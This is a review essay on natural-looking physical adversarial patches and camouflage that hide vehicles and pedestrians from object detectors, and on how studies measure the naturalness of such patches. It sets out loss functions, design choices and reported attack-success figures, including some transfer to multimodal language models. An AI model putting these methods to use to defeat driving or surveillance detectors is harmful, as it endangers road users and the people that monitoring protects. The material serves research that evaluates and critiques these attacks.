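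The generator is Stable Diffusion with a ControlNet, an added network that steers the image with further inputs, here the vehicle's outline, its pattern of light and dark, and a reference area that supplies the style. In the image-level version, the reference is a strip of pixels around the vehicle, and the generator also receives the background. In the scene-level version, the reference is something typical of that kind of scene, such as grass beside a highway.

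In the first training stage, the ControlNet learns to restyle vehicles without any detector. In the second, it also learns to fool one:

first-stage loss = structure + α × style + β × background

second-stage loss = first-stage loss + λ × attack + γ × colour

The structure loss keeps the original lightness, the style loss compares average features of the vehicle and the reference, and the background loss, used only in the image-level version, preserves the surroundings. The attack loss is the cross-entropy between the detector's output and the label "background", so it is low when the detector finds no vehicle. In these formulas, λ weights the attack loss.

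Fang and colleagues train in two stages to avoid a misleading attack loss. To save time, they estimate the finished image from a noisy one in a single step. Early in training, this estimate often contains no recognisable vehicle, so the detector finds nothing and the attack loss is low even though the generator has learned no camouflage. When they trained with all the losses from the start, the styling matched the reference less well.

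The colour loss was added to stop the vehicles' colours drifting in the second stage. It is the mean squared difference in hue and saturation between the new vehicle and the one that the frozen first-stage generator would have made. Together, the structure and colour losses push every pixel towards the lightness of the original vehicle and the colour of the first-stage version. This resembles a position-by-position content loss more than a style loss, so the generator alone evidently did not keep the appearance fixed.

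These targets are loose, however, even though Fang and colleagues weight most of the camouflage terms more heavily than the attack. In one of their runs, the structure loss has a weight of 5 and the attack loss a weight of 1. Changing the lightness of every vehicle pixel by a tenth of its range would add 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 to the total loss. If that change raised the detector's probability of "background" from 5% to 95%, the cross-entropy would fall from about 3.0 to 0.05. The optimiser could therefore make a visible change that lowers the attack loss far more than it raises the structure loss.

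### How much did the generator improve the attack?

Fang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's average precision on aerial images, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 (AP50), fell from 98.3% to 90.5% with AdvCam, 73.2% with Diff-PGD and 18.3% with their own image-level method. Participants in their human study also preferred its styling, narrowly at the image level and clearly at the scene level.

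The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator. Fang and colleagues edit the whole vehicle, but they describe AdvCam and Diff-PGD as relying on square patches. According to their appendix, these squares are the two methods' style samples, and they don't report how much of each vehicle the methods repaint. AdvCam and Diff-PGD were also designed for classifiers. Fang and colleagues gave them the same detector loss and 1,000 optimisation steps per picture, but methods built for detectors might have done better.

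Another of their experiments helps to separate the effects. They tested the generator after its first stage, when it had restyled the vehicles without ever seeing a detector. The table averages the image-level and scene-level results. LINZ is the aerial dataset, COCO contains ordinary photographs, and ViTDet is a detector based on a transformer. (The paper's table for this experiment seems to swap the final results for the two datasets, so the last column uses the main results.)

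| Dataset and detector | Clean | AdvCam | Diff-PGD | Restyled only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 89.6% | 69.8% | 84.8% | 22.9% |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8% | 82.5% | 61.0% | 69.1% | 12.4% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 15.8% |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4% | 69.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 15.9% |

Restyling alone accounts for 18% to 34% of the full method's reduction in AP50. On COCO, it lowered AP50 almost as much as AdvCam, which was optimized to fool the detector. Most of the remaining reduction comes from training against the detector, but that training also had the vehicle's whole surface available.

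On COCO, AdvCam and Diff-PGD disturbed the image structure more than the new method did, yet attacked less effectively. SSIM, which measures structural similarity between the original and altered pictures, was between 0.65 and 0.69 for these two methods and about 0.85 for the new one. SSIM doesn't measure how much area each method changed, but this result makes it less likely that area explains the entire gap in effectiveness.

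Fang and colleagues also tested two earlier patch methods on LINZ. Faster R-CNN kept an AP50 of 89.2% against the GAN method of Hu, Kung and colleagues, and 96.5% against BadPatch, a diffusion-based patch. Both patches covered less area than the new method's camouflage because they had to fit inside the vehicle. They also had to work on every picture unchanged, while the new method designs a separate camouflage for each vehicle. The large gap between these scores and the new method's 22.9% reflects all of these advantages.

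Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer version 3.5 slightly strengthened the attack on aerial images but weakened it on COCO, where ViTDet's AP50 with scene-level camouflage rose from 12.5% to 29.7%. SSIM hardly changed. Fang and colleagues call the two versions comparable, though that AP50 score more than doubled.

### Transfer to other detectors and language models

The camouflage also worked on models that were not used to train it. The table gives AP50 for the detectors. For multimodal language models, which read both text and images, it gives the share of pictures in which they correctly judged whether a vehicle was present. Each column heading names the dataset and the detector used to train the camouflage.

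| Tested model | LINZ, no attack | LINZ, Faster R-CNN | LINZ, ViTDet | COCO, no attack | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | – | 11.4% | 85.6% | – | 38.5% |
| ViTDet | 97.8% | 33.7% | – | 91.4% | 40.0% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 97.4% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 88.3% | 30.2% | 34.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.4% | 19.3% | 25.2% | 90.7% | 39.0% | 39.6% |
| Language models | 96.3% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 87.5% | 31.8% | 33.0% |

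The camouflage transferred between detectors much better than the GAN and diffusion patches did on pedestrians. On LINZ, camouflage trained against ViTDet lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 to 11.4%, while camouflage trained on Faster R-CNN itself lowered it only to 22.9%. The method therefore does not seem to depend on a weakness specific to one detector.

The method may work partly by making the vehicles hard for anything to recognise. The aerial images have a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a 4.5-metre car is only about 36 pixels long. If it takes on the colours of grass or a roof, little remains to identify it. Fang and colleagues did not report how often the language models missed vehicles after restyling alone, or whether people could still find the vehicles. Without those controls, the results don't show how much of the transfer comes from adversarial patterns and how much from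 ordinary camouflage.

The scene-level camouflage kept some of its effect against new backgrounds. When Fang and colleagues pasted camouflaged vehicles into other backgrounds of the same type, with different weather and seasons, Faster R-CNN's AP50 fell from 99.5% to 38.2%. However, they edited only two vehicles per scene type, and the test images were digital composites. They also projected camouflaged images onto small printed models, with promising but very limited results.

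### Clothes that look like camouflage

Restricting an attack to familiar patterns doesn't require an image generator. Hu, Chu and colleagues optimised the kind of camouflage print that is common on everyday clothes, made up of irregular patches in a few flat colours. They gave each colour a set of control points. A pixel is more likely to take a colour the closer it lies to that colour's points:

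weight of colour i at pixel x = Σⱼ exp(−distance(x, bᵢⱼ) / α)

Here bᵢⱼ is the j-th control point for colour i, and α sets how blurred the borders are. Dividing each weight by the sum over all colours gives a probability. When α is close to zero, nearly every pixel takes the colour of its nearest control point. This produces a Voronoi diagram, which divides the plane into cells around points.

Picking one colour at random for each pixel would block the gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation, Gumbel-softmax, that lets the optimiser move the control points to weaken the detector. Another setting, λ, controls how much the optimiser may also adjust the random draw behind each pixel. As λ rose, the attack became stronger and the print looked less like camouflage, so the trade-off remained even within this restricted design.

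One study optimised clothing prints on three-dimensional models of people wearing a T-shirt and trousers. In digital tests against the detectors they targeted, the prints succeeded in 99.36% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 94.53% on YOLOv3 and 88.77% on Deformable DETR. Random camouflage prints succeeded in at most 5.76%. The Faster R-CNN print transferred unevenly, fooling the closely related Mask R-CNN in 92.22% of cases but YOLOv3 in only 23.26%. Participants rated the naturalness of the Faster R-CNN print at 4.89 on a seven-point scale, against 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary prints.

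### Do colours or shapes carry the attack?

*CAPGen* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the patch's colours from the place where it should blend in. The K-means algorithm sorts the pixels of background photographs into three groups, and the average of each group becomes a base colour. The optimiser then chooses one of these three colours for each pixel of the patch. The palette provides the camouflage, which leaves the arrangement of the colours to provide the attack.

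They report that the arrangement matters more than the colours, so they suggest recolouring a strong patch for each new background instead of optimising another one. If this works in general, recolouring would weaken the attack very little.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, published in June 2026, reports the opposite. Its patterns have 256 seed points with fixed colours, and the optimiser changes only their positions, so it adjusts 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 for a free pattern of the same size. Replacing the whole palette of an optimised pattern removed nearly all of the adversarial effect. Changing a single colour weakened it less. In one pattern, changing the saturation of a dark green barely mattered, but lightening it to almost lime raised the detector's AP by about 0.17.

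The two findings may be compatible if the attack depends on which areas are light and which are dark. Li, Liu and colleagues believe adversarial patterns work largely through the relative values of neighbouring pixels. Recolouring a pattern would preserve these relations if light areas stayed lighter than dark ones, but an arbitrary change of palette could reverse them. The Voronoi patterns' sensitivity to lightness fits this explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly. CAPGen also allows much finer patterns than Voronoi cells do, because it chooses a colour for each pixel.

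### A distance to a chosen picture

The cheapest way to make a patch look like something specific is to penalise its distance from a picture, as MVPatch does. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, used this approach to make a driving system in the CARLA simulator see a stop sign in a picture of a flower:

total loss = attack loss + k × ‖patch − picture‖₂

This loss needs no generator, style network or three-dimensional model, but it depends heavily on the picture. A mountain scene gave poor results, so the researchers chose a red camellia, which already resembles a stop sign in colour and shape. Part of the attack's strength therefore came from the choice of disguise, much as the strength of a GAN patch varied with its subject.

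Size also mattered in their experiments. The flower worked when it was as large as a real stop sign, but not at the size of a normal T-shirt. When they enlarged the simulated pedestrian until the flower matched a stop sign, the attack worked again. A design spread across two moving pedestrians made the car stop in up to half of the runs, while a single pedestrian never made it stop in ten runs.

### How much of the gain comes from area?

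Patch size has a large effect even when the method stays the same. When Hu, Kung and colleagues changed only the scale of their GAN patch, YOLOv4-tiny's AP was 1.64% at a scale of 0.3, 17.27% at 0.2 and 74.60% at 0.1. This range is wider than the gap between the GAN patch and the conspicuous 2019 patch on any of their detectors. An attacker could easily make up for a natural look with a larger patch, so comparing a small patch with a design that covers a whole vehicle gives little information about which method is better.

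A fair test of a whole-surface design needs another design that covers the same surface. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, provide one for cars in the CARLA simulator. They optimise a repeating texture and project it onto the car from three directions, so it fits cars of different shapes. Their attack loss is −log(1 − s), where s is the highest detection score for any class among boxes that closely match the car. If s comes from a sigmoid, the slope of this loss with respect to the sigmoid's input is s, so the gradient stays large when the detection score is high. A smoothness loss and a colour loss provide the camouflage. The colour loss compares each pixel with the nearest of the background's dominant colours.

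They compared AP50 for this texture with random and ordinary camouflage patterns that they had not optimised against any detector.

| Surface of the car | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 90.67% | 92.20% | 87.84% | 94.30% |
| Random pattern | 70.01% | 79.01% | 74.41% | 69.09% |
| Ordinary camouflage | 60.26% | 59.48% | 58.71% | 67.21% |
| ACTIVE | 19.52% | 33.56% | 41.70% | 45.08% |

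Ordinary camouflage accounts for 43% of ACTIVE's effect on YOLOv3, the detector it was optimised on, and for 55% to 63% on the other three detectors. The random pattern harmed YOLOv3 more than two earlier adversarial textures did, one of which covered the whole car. Suryanto and colleagues attribute this to the software used to design those textures, which did not reproduce light reflections. If they had been compared only with normal paint, both textures would have looked like successful attacks.

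These results also weaken the argument by Hu, Kung and colleagues that a natural look must reduce attack strength because detectors have learned to ignore the distortions in ordinary images. Ordinary camouflage on a car evidently does impair detection, and natural patterns that are rare in the training images can do so without any optimisation.

ACTIVE's camouflage losses weaken its attack relatively little. With the attack loss alone, YOLOv3's AP50 fell from 93.01% to 22.48%. With both camouflage losses added, it fell to 28.22%, making the drop 8% smaller. Adding only the smoothness loss strengthened the attack slightly, lowering AP50 to 20.21%. But the resulting design looks less natural than a convincing patch of rust would. Suryanto and colleagues compare it to graffiti and concede that it is still abstract, so the attack may have stayed strong partly because the design only had to look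 modestly natural.

Covering the whole garment did almost nothing by itself. Hu, Chu and colleagues tested several designs on the same simulated garments, repeating the older patches across the fabric. The table gives attack success against Faster R-CNN. An attack succeeds if no detected box overlaps the person by more than the threshold, so the lower threshold is the stricter test.

| Design | Success at threshold 0.5 | Success at threshold 0.1 |
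|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.10% | 1.02% |
| GAN patch, repeated | 67.40% | 43.66% |
| 2019 patch, repeated | 85.97% | 72.27% |
| Earlier conspicuous texture | 99.98% | 21.73% |
| Optimised camouflage | 99.52% | 99.21% |

With the same coverage, the optimised camouflage print was far stronger than the GAN patch and, at the stricter threshold, stronger than every conspicuous design. This is the best evidence here that a natural-looking design can improve the balance and not just use more space. However, the comparison favours the camouflage print because it was optimised on three-dimensional clothes, while the two repeated patches were designed as single flat pictures. The comparison shows that camouflage prints can be very strong attacks, but not that they can match the best unrestricted print trained the same way.

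The Voronoi experiments separate the effect of coverage from the effect of training more clearly. The researchers optimised some patterns as patches pasted onto people and others as whole garments, then tested both kinds in both settings. The figures are reductions in AP compared with random patterns in the same colours.

| Training | Tested as a pasted patch | Tested as a whole garment |
|---|---|---|
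| As a pasted patch | 0.02–0.06 | 0.06–0.08 |
| As a whole garment | 0.04–0.07 | 0.35–0.51 |

A larger area hardly strengthened patterns optimised as patches, and training on garments hardly helped when the pattern covered a small area. Only combining garment training with a larger area had a large effect. The two settings also used different photographs, and the garment images were computer-generated. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* suggests that the smaller training set for the pasted patches may explain some of the difference. Even so, the results contradict the idea that more coverage makes any adversarial pattern stronger.

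The least varied palette gave the strongest attack in the pasted-patch test, but on garments a night palette was the strongest, and with new backgrounds the least varied palette was the weakest. A palette's effect depends on where the pattern appears, so one test can't establish how much a particular set of colours restricts an attack.

Whole-surface designs give an optimiser more area in which to find a strong pattern that still looks ordinary, and the clothing results suggest that it can find one. The evidence for image generators is weaker. They made natural-looking patches that were nearly as strong as a conspicuous one on the detectors they targeted, but much weaker on average across detectors. Fang and colleagues used a generator to make a strong attack that transferred well, but their design covered an entire vehicle. To find out how much the generator contributed, researchers would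 have to compare the attack strength of different methods on the same area and at equal naturalness.

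## How is visual naturalness measured?

Comparing attacks at equal naturalness requires a way to measure naturalness, and many papers don't use one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks. Papers claimed that 20 of these were natural or stealthy, but 11 of the claims had no experiment to support them, and only five were tested on people. Those five tests used very different methods and often ignored the gap between the attacks and ordinary images.

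The result of a human study also depends on what participants are asked. A patch that would draw no comment on the street may be obvious when participants compare it with a photograph of the same object without the patch.

### Judging one image at a time

Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam on 130 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They attacked each of 150 ImageNet photographs in three ways, using AdvCam, PGD (limited to changes of 16 steps in 255 per pixel) and a conspicuous patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. Participants saw one image at a time and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". They called the AdvCam images natural in 80.7% of cases, the PGD images in 77.3% and the patch images in 19.0%.

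The plain patch clearly did worst, but the order of AdvCam and PGD is uncertain. Duan and colleagues collected 1,953 judgements and report an uncertainty of about 1.5 points on each percentage, which matches the standard error for about 650 judgements per method. The 3.4-point difference between AdvCam and PGD therefore has a standard error of about 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

Participants saw no unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how close 80.7% is to the best possible score. Real ImageNet photographs might not reach 100% either. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of altered images, that many are old, with low resolution and uneven lighting that people may now find odd. The disguise was also easy because Duan and colleagues took the style for each picture from another photograph in the same category. For example,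 they styled a backpack to look like another backpack.

They also removed the failed attacks before the study, which left 132 PGD images, 122 AdvCam images and 101 images with a plain patch. AdvCam raises its attack weight until it succeeds, so its failures had reached the highest weight and probably looked the worst. There is a case for excluding failures, since an image that doesn't fool the classifier poses no threat, but counting them moves AdvCam from first to second, behind PGD. If the judgements were spread evenly over the images, 66% of AdvCam attempts both fooled the classifier and looked natural (0.807 × 122/150), compared with 68% for PGD and 13% for the plain patch.

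PGD's good score applies only to digital images. For a printed attack on a wood texture, Duan and colleagues had to let PGD change pixel values by up to 128 intensity levels, and they judged the result much less stealthy than AdvCam's. They did not ask participants to rate the printed versions.

Hu, Kung and colleagues, who searched a GAN's images for patches, measured naturalness with two surveys. In the first, 24 people saw three GAN patches and 12 patches from two earlier attacks, and voted for those that looked natural. Among the published examples, the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues got 8.3% of the possible votes, a patch from the other earlier attack got 50%, and two GAN patches got 66.7% and 75%. In the second survey, another 24 people judged six GAN patches and six real pictures. The published examples were a real picture, which got 100%, and a GAN patch, which got 62.5%.

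A single vote changes these scores by about 4 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Participants also saw each patch in isolation, so their votes show whether a picture of a dog looks real, not whether it would look normal on a T-shirt.

*Patch of Invisibility*, which describes a black-box attack with a similar generator, reports a survey in which 40 people rated patches from 1 to 7 after reading a definition of a natural image as a realistic depiction of the real world, with genuine lighting and structure. The ratings were then converted to a scale from 0 to 100, on which one of the nine patches scored exactly 0 and another exactly 100. If 0 and 100 corresponded to ratings of 1 and 7, all 40 people must have given the first patch a 1 and the second a 7. More likely, the conversion set the lowest-rated patch to 0 and the highest-rated to 100, in which case a score of 100 only means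 that a patch was rated the most natural of the nine.

The survey's results also depend heavily on the choice of examples. Its three patches by Hu, Kung and colleagues scored 25, 54 and 100, a range far wider than the gap between their average of 59.6 and the new method's 72.3.

### Comparing images side by side

Fang and colleagues, whose method repaints whole vehicles, asked participants which of three methods best matched a reference area. They saw the reference area, the original photograph with a box around the vehicle, and the three edited versions.

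| Reference area | Fang and colleagues | Diff-PGD | AdvCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's surroundings | 53.1% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Something typical of the scene | 85.3% | 11.7% | 3.0% |

This question tests how faithfully a method copies a style, so a car painted to look like a tree could win and still draw attention on the street. The box also showed participants where to look, so the study could not test whether they would have noticed the vehicle on their own. Because participants had to choose one of the three, a method could win even if all three results looked strange.

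Fang and colleagues avoided asking which method looked most natural because the methods also differ in attack strength and in how well they preserve the vehicle's shape, which could influence the answers. That is a good reason when comparing styles. But people would also notice a distorted shape, so controlling for it leaves out part of the effect when assessing stealth.

In a separate study, participants compared the full method with two versions that each lacked one component, and chose the vehicle that "best matches the environment / appears most natural". They chose the full version in 71.4% of cases on aerial images and 94.6% on ordinary photographs. However, the question combines two criteria, and a grass-coloured car may match its environment without looking natural.

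*IAP* (2025), which presents a method for making nearly invisible patches, used a detection test. The 28 participants saw pairs of clean and attacked images and answered whether the left image, the right, both or neither had been attacked. They identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for IAP and 94.5% for a comparison attack, MPGD. All the participants had a background in machine learning and most were familiar with adversarial examples, so they were better prepared to spot an attack than an ordinary passer-by.

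Comparing a patched image with a clean copy is a suitable test for a patch that is meant to be invisible. A rust patch would fail this test even if it looked like real rust, because anyone can see the difference between a rusty door and a clean one. But people on the street have no clean copy to compare it with.

People who see a patch from a car have less time to look at it than most study participants. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a study that showed participants each image for only two seconds, then gave them ten seconds to rate its artefacts from 1 to 5. Each person rated 25 original images and 25 from each of three attacks. The short display is closer to a glance from a car, and the originals provide a baseline. However, a practice round included two images with obvious noise, so participants knew what kind of fault to look for.

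### The PAN benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset in the driving simulator CARLA to compare attacks under the same conditions. It shows a car in seven versions: one clean, one with a harmless painted design, and one for each of five attacks (CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS). Each version appears in 384 combinations of background, lighting, distance, pitch (the camera's vertical angle) and yaw (its angle around the car), giving 2,688 images.

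The 126 participants, recruited on campus, were about 22 years old on average. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, so each image received 15 ratings, at least ten of which passed quality checks.

MeshAdv was the most natural attack, with an average rating of 2.77, but the clean car scored 3.93. The clean car was well short of the maximum of 5, perhaps because the scenes were visibly computer-generated, so comparing an attack with the top of the scale would exaggerate its unnaturalness. The 1.16-point gap between MeshAdv and the clean car may still overstate the effect of the adversarial pattern, because people may also find an ordinary painted design less natural than plain paint. Comparing MeshAdv with the version with the harmless design would separate the two effects.

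Changing the viewing conditions improved naturalness by up to 34.73%. The cars looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light, at a pitch of 0° and at a yaw of 90°. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at a distance of 10 metres and at yaw angles of 135° and 180°. A study with only one camera position could therefore rank either attack as more natural, depending on the position, even if it treated both identically.

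The picture used as a disguise also affected the naturalness ratings. Li and colleagues first used a bird for UPC, the cartoon character Pikachu for AdvCam and a smile for DAS. Replacing these with a cat, the most natural picture they tested, raised the ratings by 8.09%, 6.01% and 5.04%, respectively. In an additional study, they found that naturalness also depended on how the picture related to the vehicle.

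PAN's poor rating of AdvCam is for a Pikachu cartoon on a car, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge AdvCam with mud or rust. Duan and colleagues, who developed AdvCam, had used Pikachu as a logo on a sports jersey, where a cartoon is unremarkable, and had given traffic signs stains. The rating improved with a cat, but cats are hardly more usual on cars, so that result doesn't settle how AdvCam would rate with mud or rust either.

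In the eye-tracking data, participants rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that guide people's eyes elsewhere. But people judging a picture probably look longer at whatever seems wrong, so the unnatural appearance may have caused the gaze pattern. DAS was designed to evade human attention, yet it produced no distinctive gaze pattern.

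PAN also consists of still images, whereas a driver would see the patch from a moving car. According to *AdvScene*, fixed-image benchmarks limit how systematically researchers can vary the viewpoint or camera path for one patch in one scene.

### When do two images look equally natural?

A study that finds no significant difference between attacked and clean images has not shown that they look the same, because it may simply have had too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore define imperceptibility with a tolerance Δ:

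|average rating of attacked images − average rating of originals| ≤ Δ

The ratings measure how modified an image seems to people. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance, Δ, to 0.2. An attack passes only if the whole plausible range of the difference, not just its average, lies within this tolerance.

Duan and colleagues concluded that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from about −1 to 8 percentage points. This rules out a large disadvantage for AdvCam but does not establish that the two are equal to within, say, 5 points.

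Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that alter whole images, three by changing colours and three with diffusion models. They excluded people who failed colour vision or comprehension tests, checked that the rest were paying attention, and avoided hinting at what they should expect to see. The 346 participants gave more than 34,000 ratings, and all six attacks failed the imperceptibility test.

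None of these attacks used a patch, but the test could suit camouflaged patches. Participants judge each image without seeing its original, so a convincing rust patch could pass as natural. The test also compares attacked images with photographs from the same source, so an attack isn't penalised for starting from a poor photograph.

### Do automatic scores agree with people?

Human studies take time and money, so many papers rely on SSIM and LPIPS, which compare an altered image with its original. Li and colleagues checked these and other scores against the PAN ratings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if a score ranks the images as people do, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

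A naturalness score can correlate moderately with human judgments and still misorder many pairs of patches. Suppose people rank five patches 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the score ranks them 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The correlation is 0.5, but the score puts four of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

The last two rows of the table are networks that Li and colleagues trained on the PAN ratings, including their own predictor, DPA. The real photographs are a separate set of 504 images that people also rated.

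| Score | Correlation on simulated images | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS (LPIPS with random transformations) | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| Standard ResNet-50 network | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |

LPIPS measures difference, so its correlation with naturalness should be negative, or positive if the researchers reversed its sign. Because the correlation was positive in one set of images and negative in the other, LPIPS must have ranked one set the wrong way round. Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to judge the naturalness of physical attacks, though they consider SSIM the best substitute when DPA isn't available.

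Even these correlations may overstate how well the scores measure naturalness. Li and colleagues averaged their results over the different versions of the car. If they calculated a separate correlation for each version, the figures show how well a score follows changes in view and lighting, not whether it identifies the more natural-looking attack.

DPA learns one reference vector for each of the five rating levels. It compares an image's features with each vector, converts the similarities to probabilities and calculates the predicted rating as

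predicted rating = Σ level × probability of that level

During training, one loss term matches the probabilities to the spread of human ratings, and another matches the areas that influence the network to the areas where people looked. The two terms raised the correlation on simulated images from 0.69 to 0.75. The ResNet-50 network still did much better than SSIM without either term, so most of the gain came from training on human ratings of similar images. On real photographs, DPA's lead over SSIM was only 0.07.

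### Why similarity is a poor substitute for naturalness

Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns corrupt the network features on which scores such as LPIPS depend. SSIM uses no network, so its problem must lie elsewhere. For two small windows x and y, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Suppose x is a plain car door and y is a patch of the same average brightness. The door's variance and the covariance are both zero, so the formula reduces to c₂ / (σᵧ² + c₂), which depends only on the patch's contrast.

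On a plain surface, SSIM gives higher scores to patches with lower contrast, whether or not their texture is natural. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the usual c₂ of 0.0009, any patch with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about 0.08, whether it is a photograph of real rust or random noise. A faint artificial pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues use SSIM and LPIPS as their evidence that CamoShift is stealthy. They compared the patched area of each vehicle with the original surface for seven attacks, four of which appear in the table. YOLOPatch is the conspicuous 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, and DPatch is another early attack on detectors.

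| Attack | SSIM (higher means more similar) | LPIPS (lower means more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 0.9303 | 0.0724 |
| AdvCam | 0.9476 | 0.0938 |
| YOLOPatch | 0.9483 | 0.0808 |
| CamoShift | 0.9745 | 0.0648 |

YOLOPatch beats AdvCam on both SSIM and LPIPS. The difference in SSIM is tiny, but a measure of naturalness should clearly separate a camouflaged patch from a conspicuous one. The two scores also rank the seven attacks differently. DPatch ranks second by LPIPS but sixth by SSIM, while AdvCam ranks sixth by LPIPS but third by SSIM.

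CamoShift's first place is also weak evidence, because its optimiser directly improves both scores during training. Its rust and floral versions had nearly identical SSIM scores and almost equal LPIPS scores (0.0602 and 0.0610). Either the finished patches looked much alike or the scores did not reflect the difference between rust and flowers. The scores therefore do not show that people would find a floral patch on a vehicle as natural as a rusty one.

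Measuring similarity to a chosen picture has the same weakness. MVPatch's naturalness metric gives the picture itself a score of 100, even if nobody would expect to see that picture on a person's clothes.

### Can a language model replace human judges?

Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, judge the pictures from their study. It consistently flagged the altered images for four of the six attacks, whereas people had noticed all six. The researchers recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen. This makes sense because an attack that GPT-4o flags probably needs more work, but one it misses may still be obvious to people.

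An adversarial image might also mislead the model judging its naturalness. Fang and colleagues' camouflage made language models miss most vehicles in aerial images, and a model that misses a vehicle may also fail to detect that it looks unnatural. Similarly, if an attacker includes DPA in the optimisation, this could raise a patch's predicted rating without making the patch look any more natural to people.

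### What a sound evaluation reports

The question participants answer should match the claim. To show that people would overlook a patch, researchers could give participants an unrelated task, such as following a route, and ask afterwards whether anything looked odd. Participants in the studies above were all told to judge the images, which makes them more attentive than a passer-by.

Two controls are necessary. The first is a set of clean images, displayed the same way as the attacked ones, to establish the highest score participants are likely to give. The second is a set of images with harmless decorations of the same kind and size as the patch, to show how much of the drop in score comes from having any sticker or stain at all. For a rust patch, the best decoration is real rust. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on photographs of clean and naturally damaged traffic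 signs in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, and similar photographs of damaged signs could serve as the second control.

Researchers should also choose several distances, angles and lighting conditions before seeing the results, and report the ratings for each, because an average can hide changes in how methods rank from one condition to another. They should report how many attacks failed and include the ratings for those attacks, because leaving them out could raise the naturalness score of a method that fails on difficult pictures.

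Studies should record both attack success and naturalness for each image, because separate percentages don't determine how many images achieve both. Suppose 80% of a method's images fool the detector and 80% look natural. The share that does both could be between 60% and 80%. It would be 64% if the two properties were unrelated, but it is probably lower because stronger attacks tend to look less natural.

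## Do styled patches still work when printed and photographed?

Some styled patches still work after printing. In one driving test, a styled patch on the back of a car cut the share of video frames in which a detector found the car from 90.70% to 5.16%. It is less clear how much the styling weakens a printed patch, because none of the physical tests described below includes an unstyled version of the same patch.

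### What a photograph removes

Screens mix red, green and blue light, while printers use inks that absorb light, and most inks cannot reproduce the purest screen colours. The printer substitutes the nearest colour it can make, and the camera then shifts the colours again, depending on the lighting and its settings. Patches styled as rust, mud or bark may have an advantage, because ordinary inks reproduce their dull colours well.

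Distance removes fine detail. A flat patch of width W that faces a camera at distance d covers about

width in pixels = f × W / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a patch 24 centimetres wide covers 240 pixels at 1 metre and 60 pixels at 4 metres. Stripes 2 millimetres wide cover two pixels each at the shorter distance. At the longer one, each pixel takes in two stripes and records only their average. Many detectors also shrink a photograph before processing it, which removes more detail. Turning the patch away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its width by cos θ, so at 60° the pattern looks half as wide but just as tall.

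Glare reduces contrast because reflected light adds a similar amount of brightness to the dark and light parts of a pattern. Suppose the dark parts of a rust patch reflect 20% of the light and the light parts 30%, and glare adds 50 percentage points to both. The light parts go from being 50% brighter than the dark parts to only 14% brighter. Under the same glare, the white parts of a black and white pattern that reflects 5% and 80% are still more than twice as bright as the black parts.

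### Should styled patches lose more?

The glare example suggests that a low-contrast patch has less to spare when a camera adds noise. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, designed a loss for printed patches that reflects this concern:

appearance loss = (μ − 0.5)² + max(0, σ_min − σ) + smoothness term

Here μ is the patch's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the spread of its pixel values. The first term keeps the patch away from extremes of brightness that are hard to print. The second penalises a patch whose spread falls below a minimum, because too little variation would weaken the attack. CamoShift's colour loss does the opposite on a plain vehicle panel, where it rewards a spread close to zero.

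Some natural styles have high contrast and coarse detail. Rust, for example, can have large dark flakes on pale paint, and a style loss lets the optimiser put much of the attack into these larger shapes. Whether a styled patch loses more attack strength in print than a conspicuous one therefore depends on the style and on the scale of the pattern that misleads the model.

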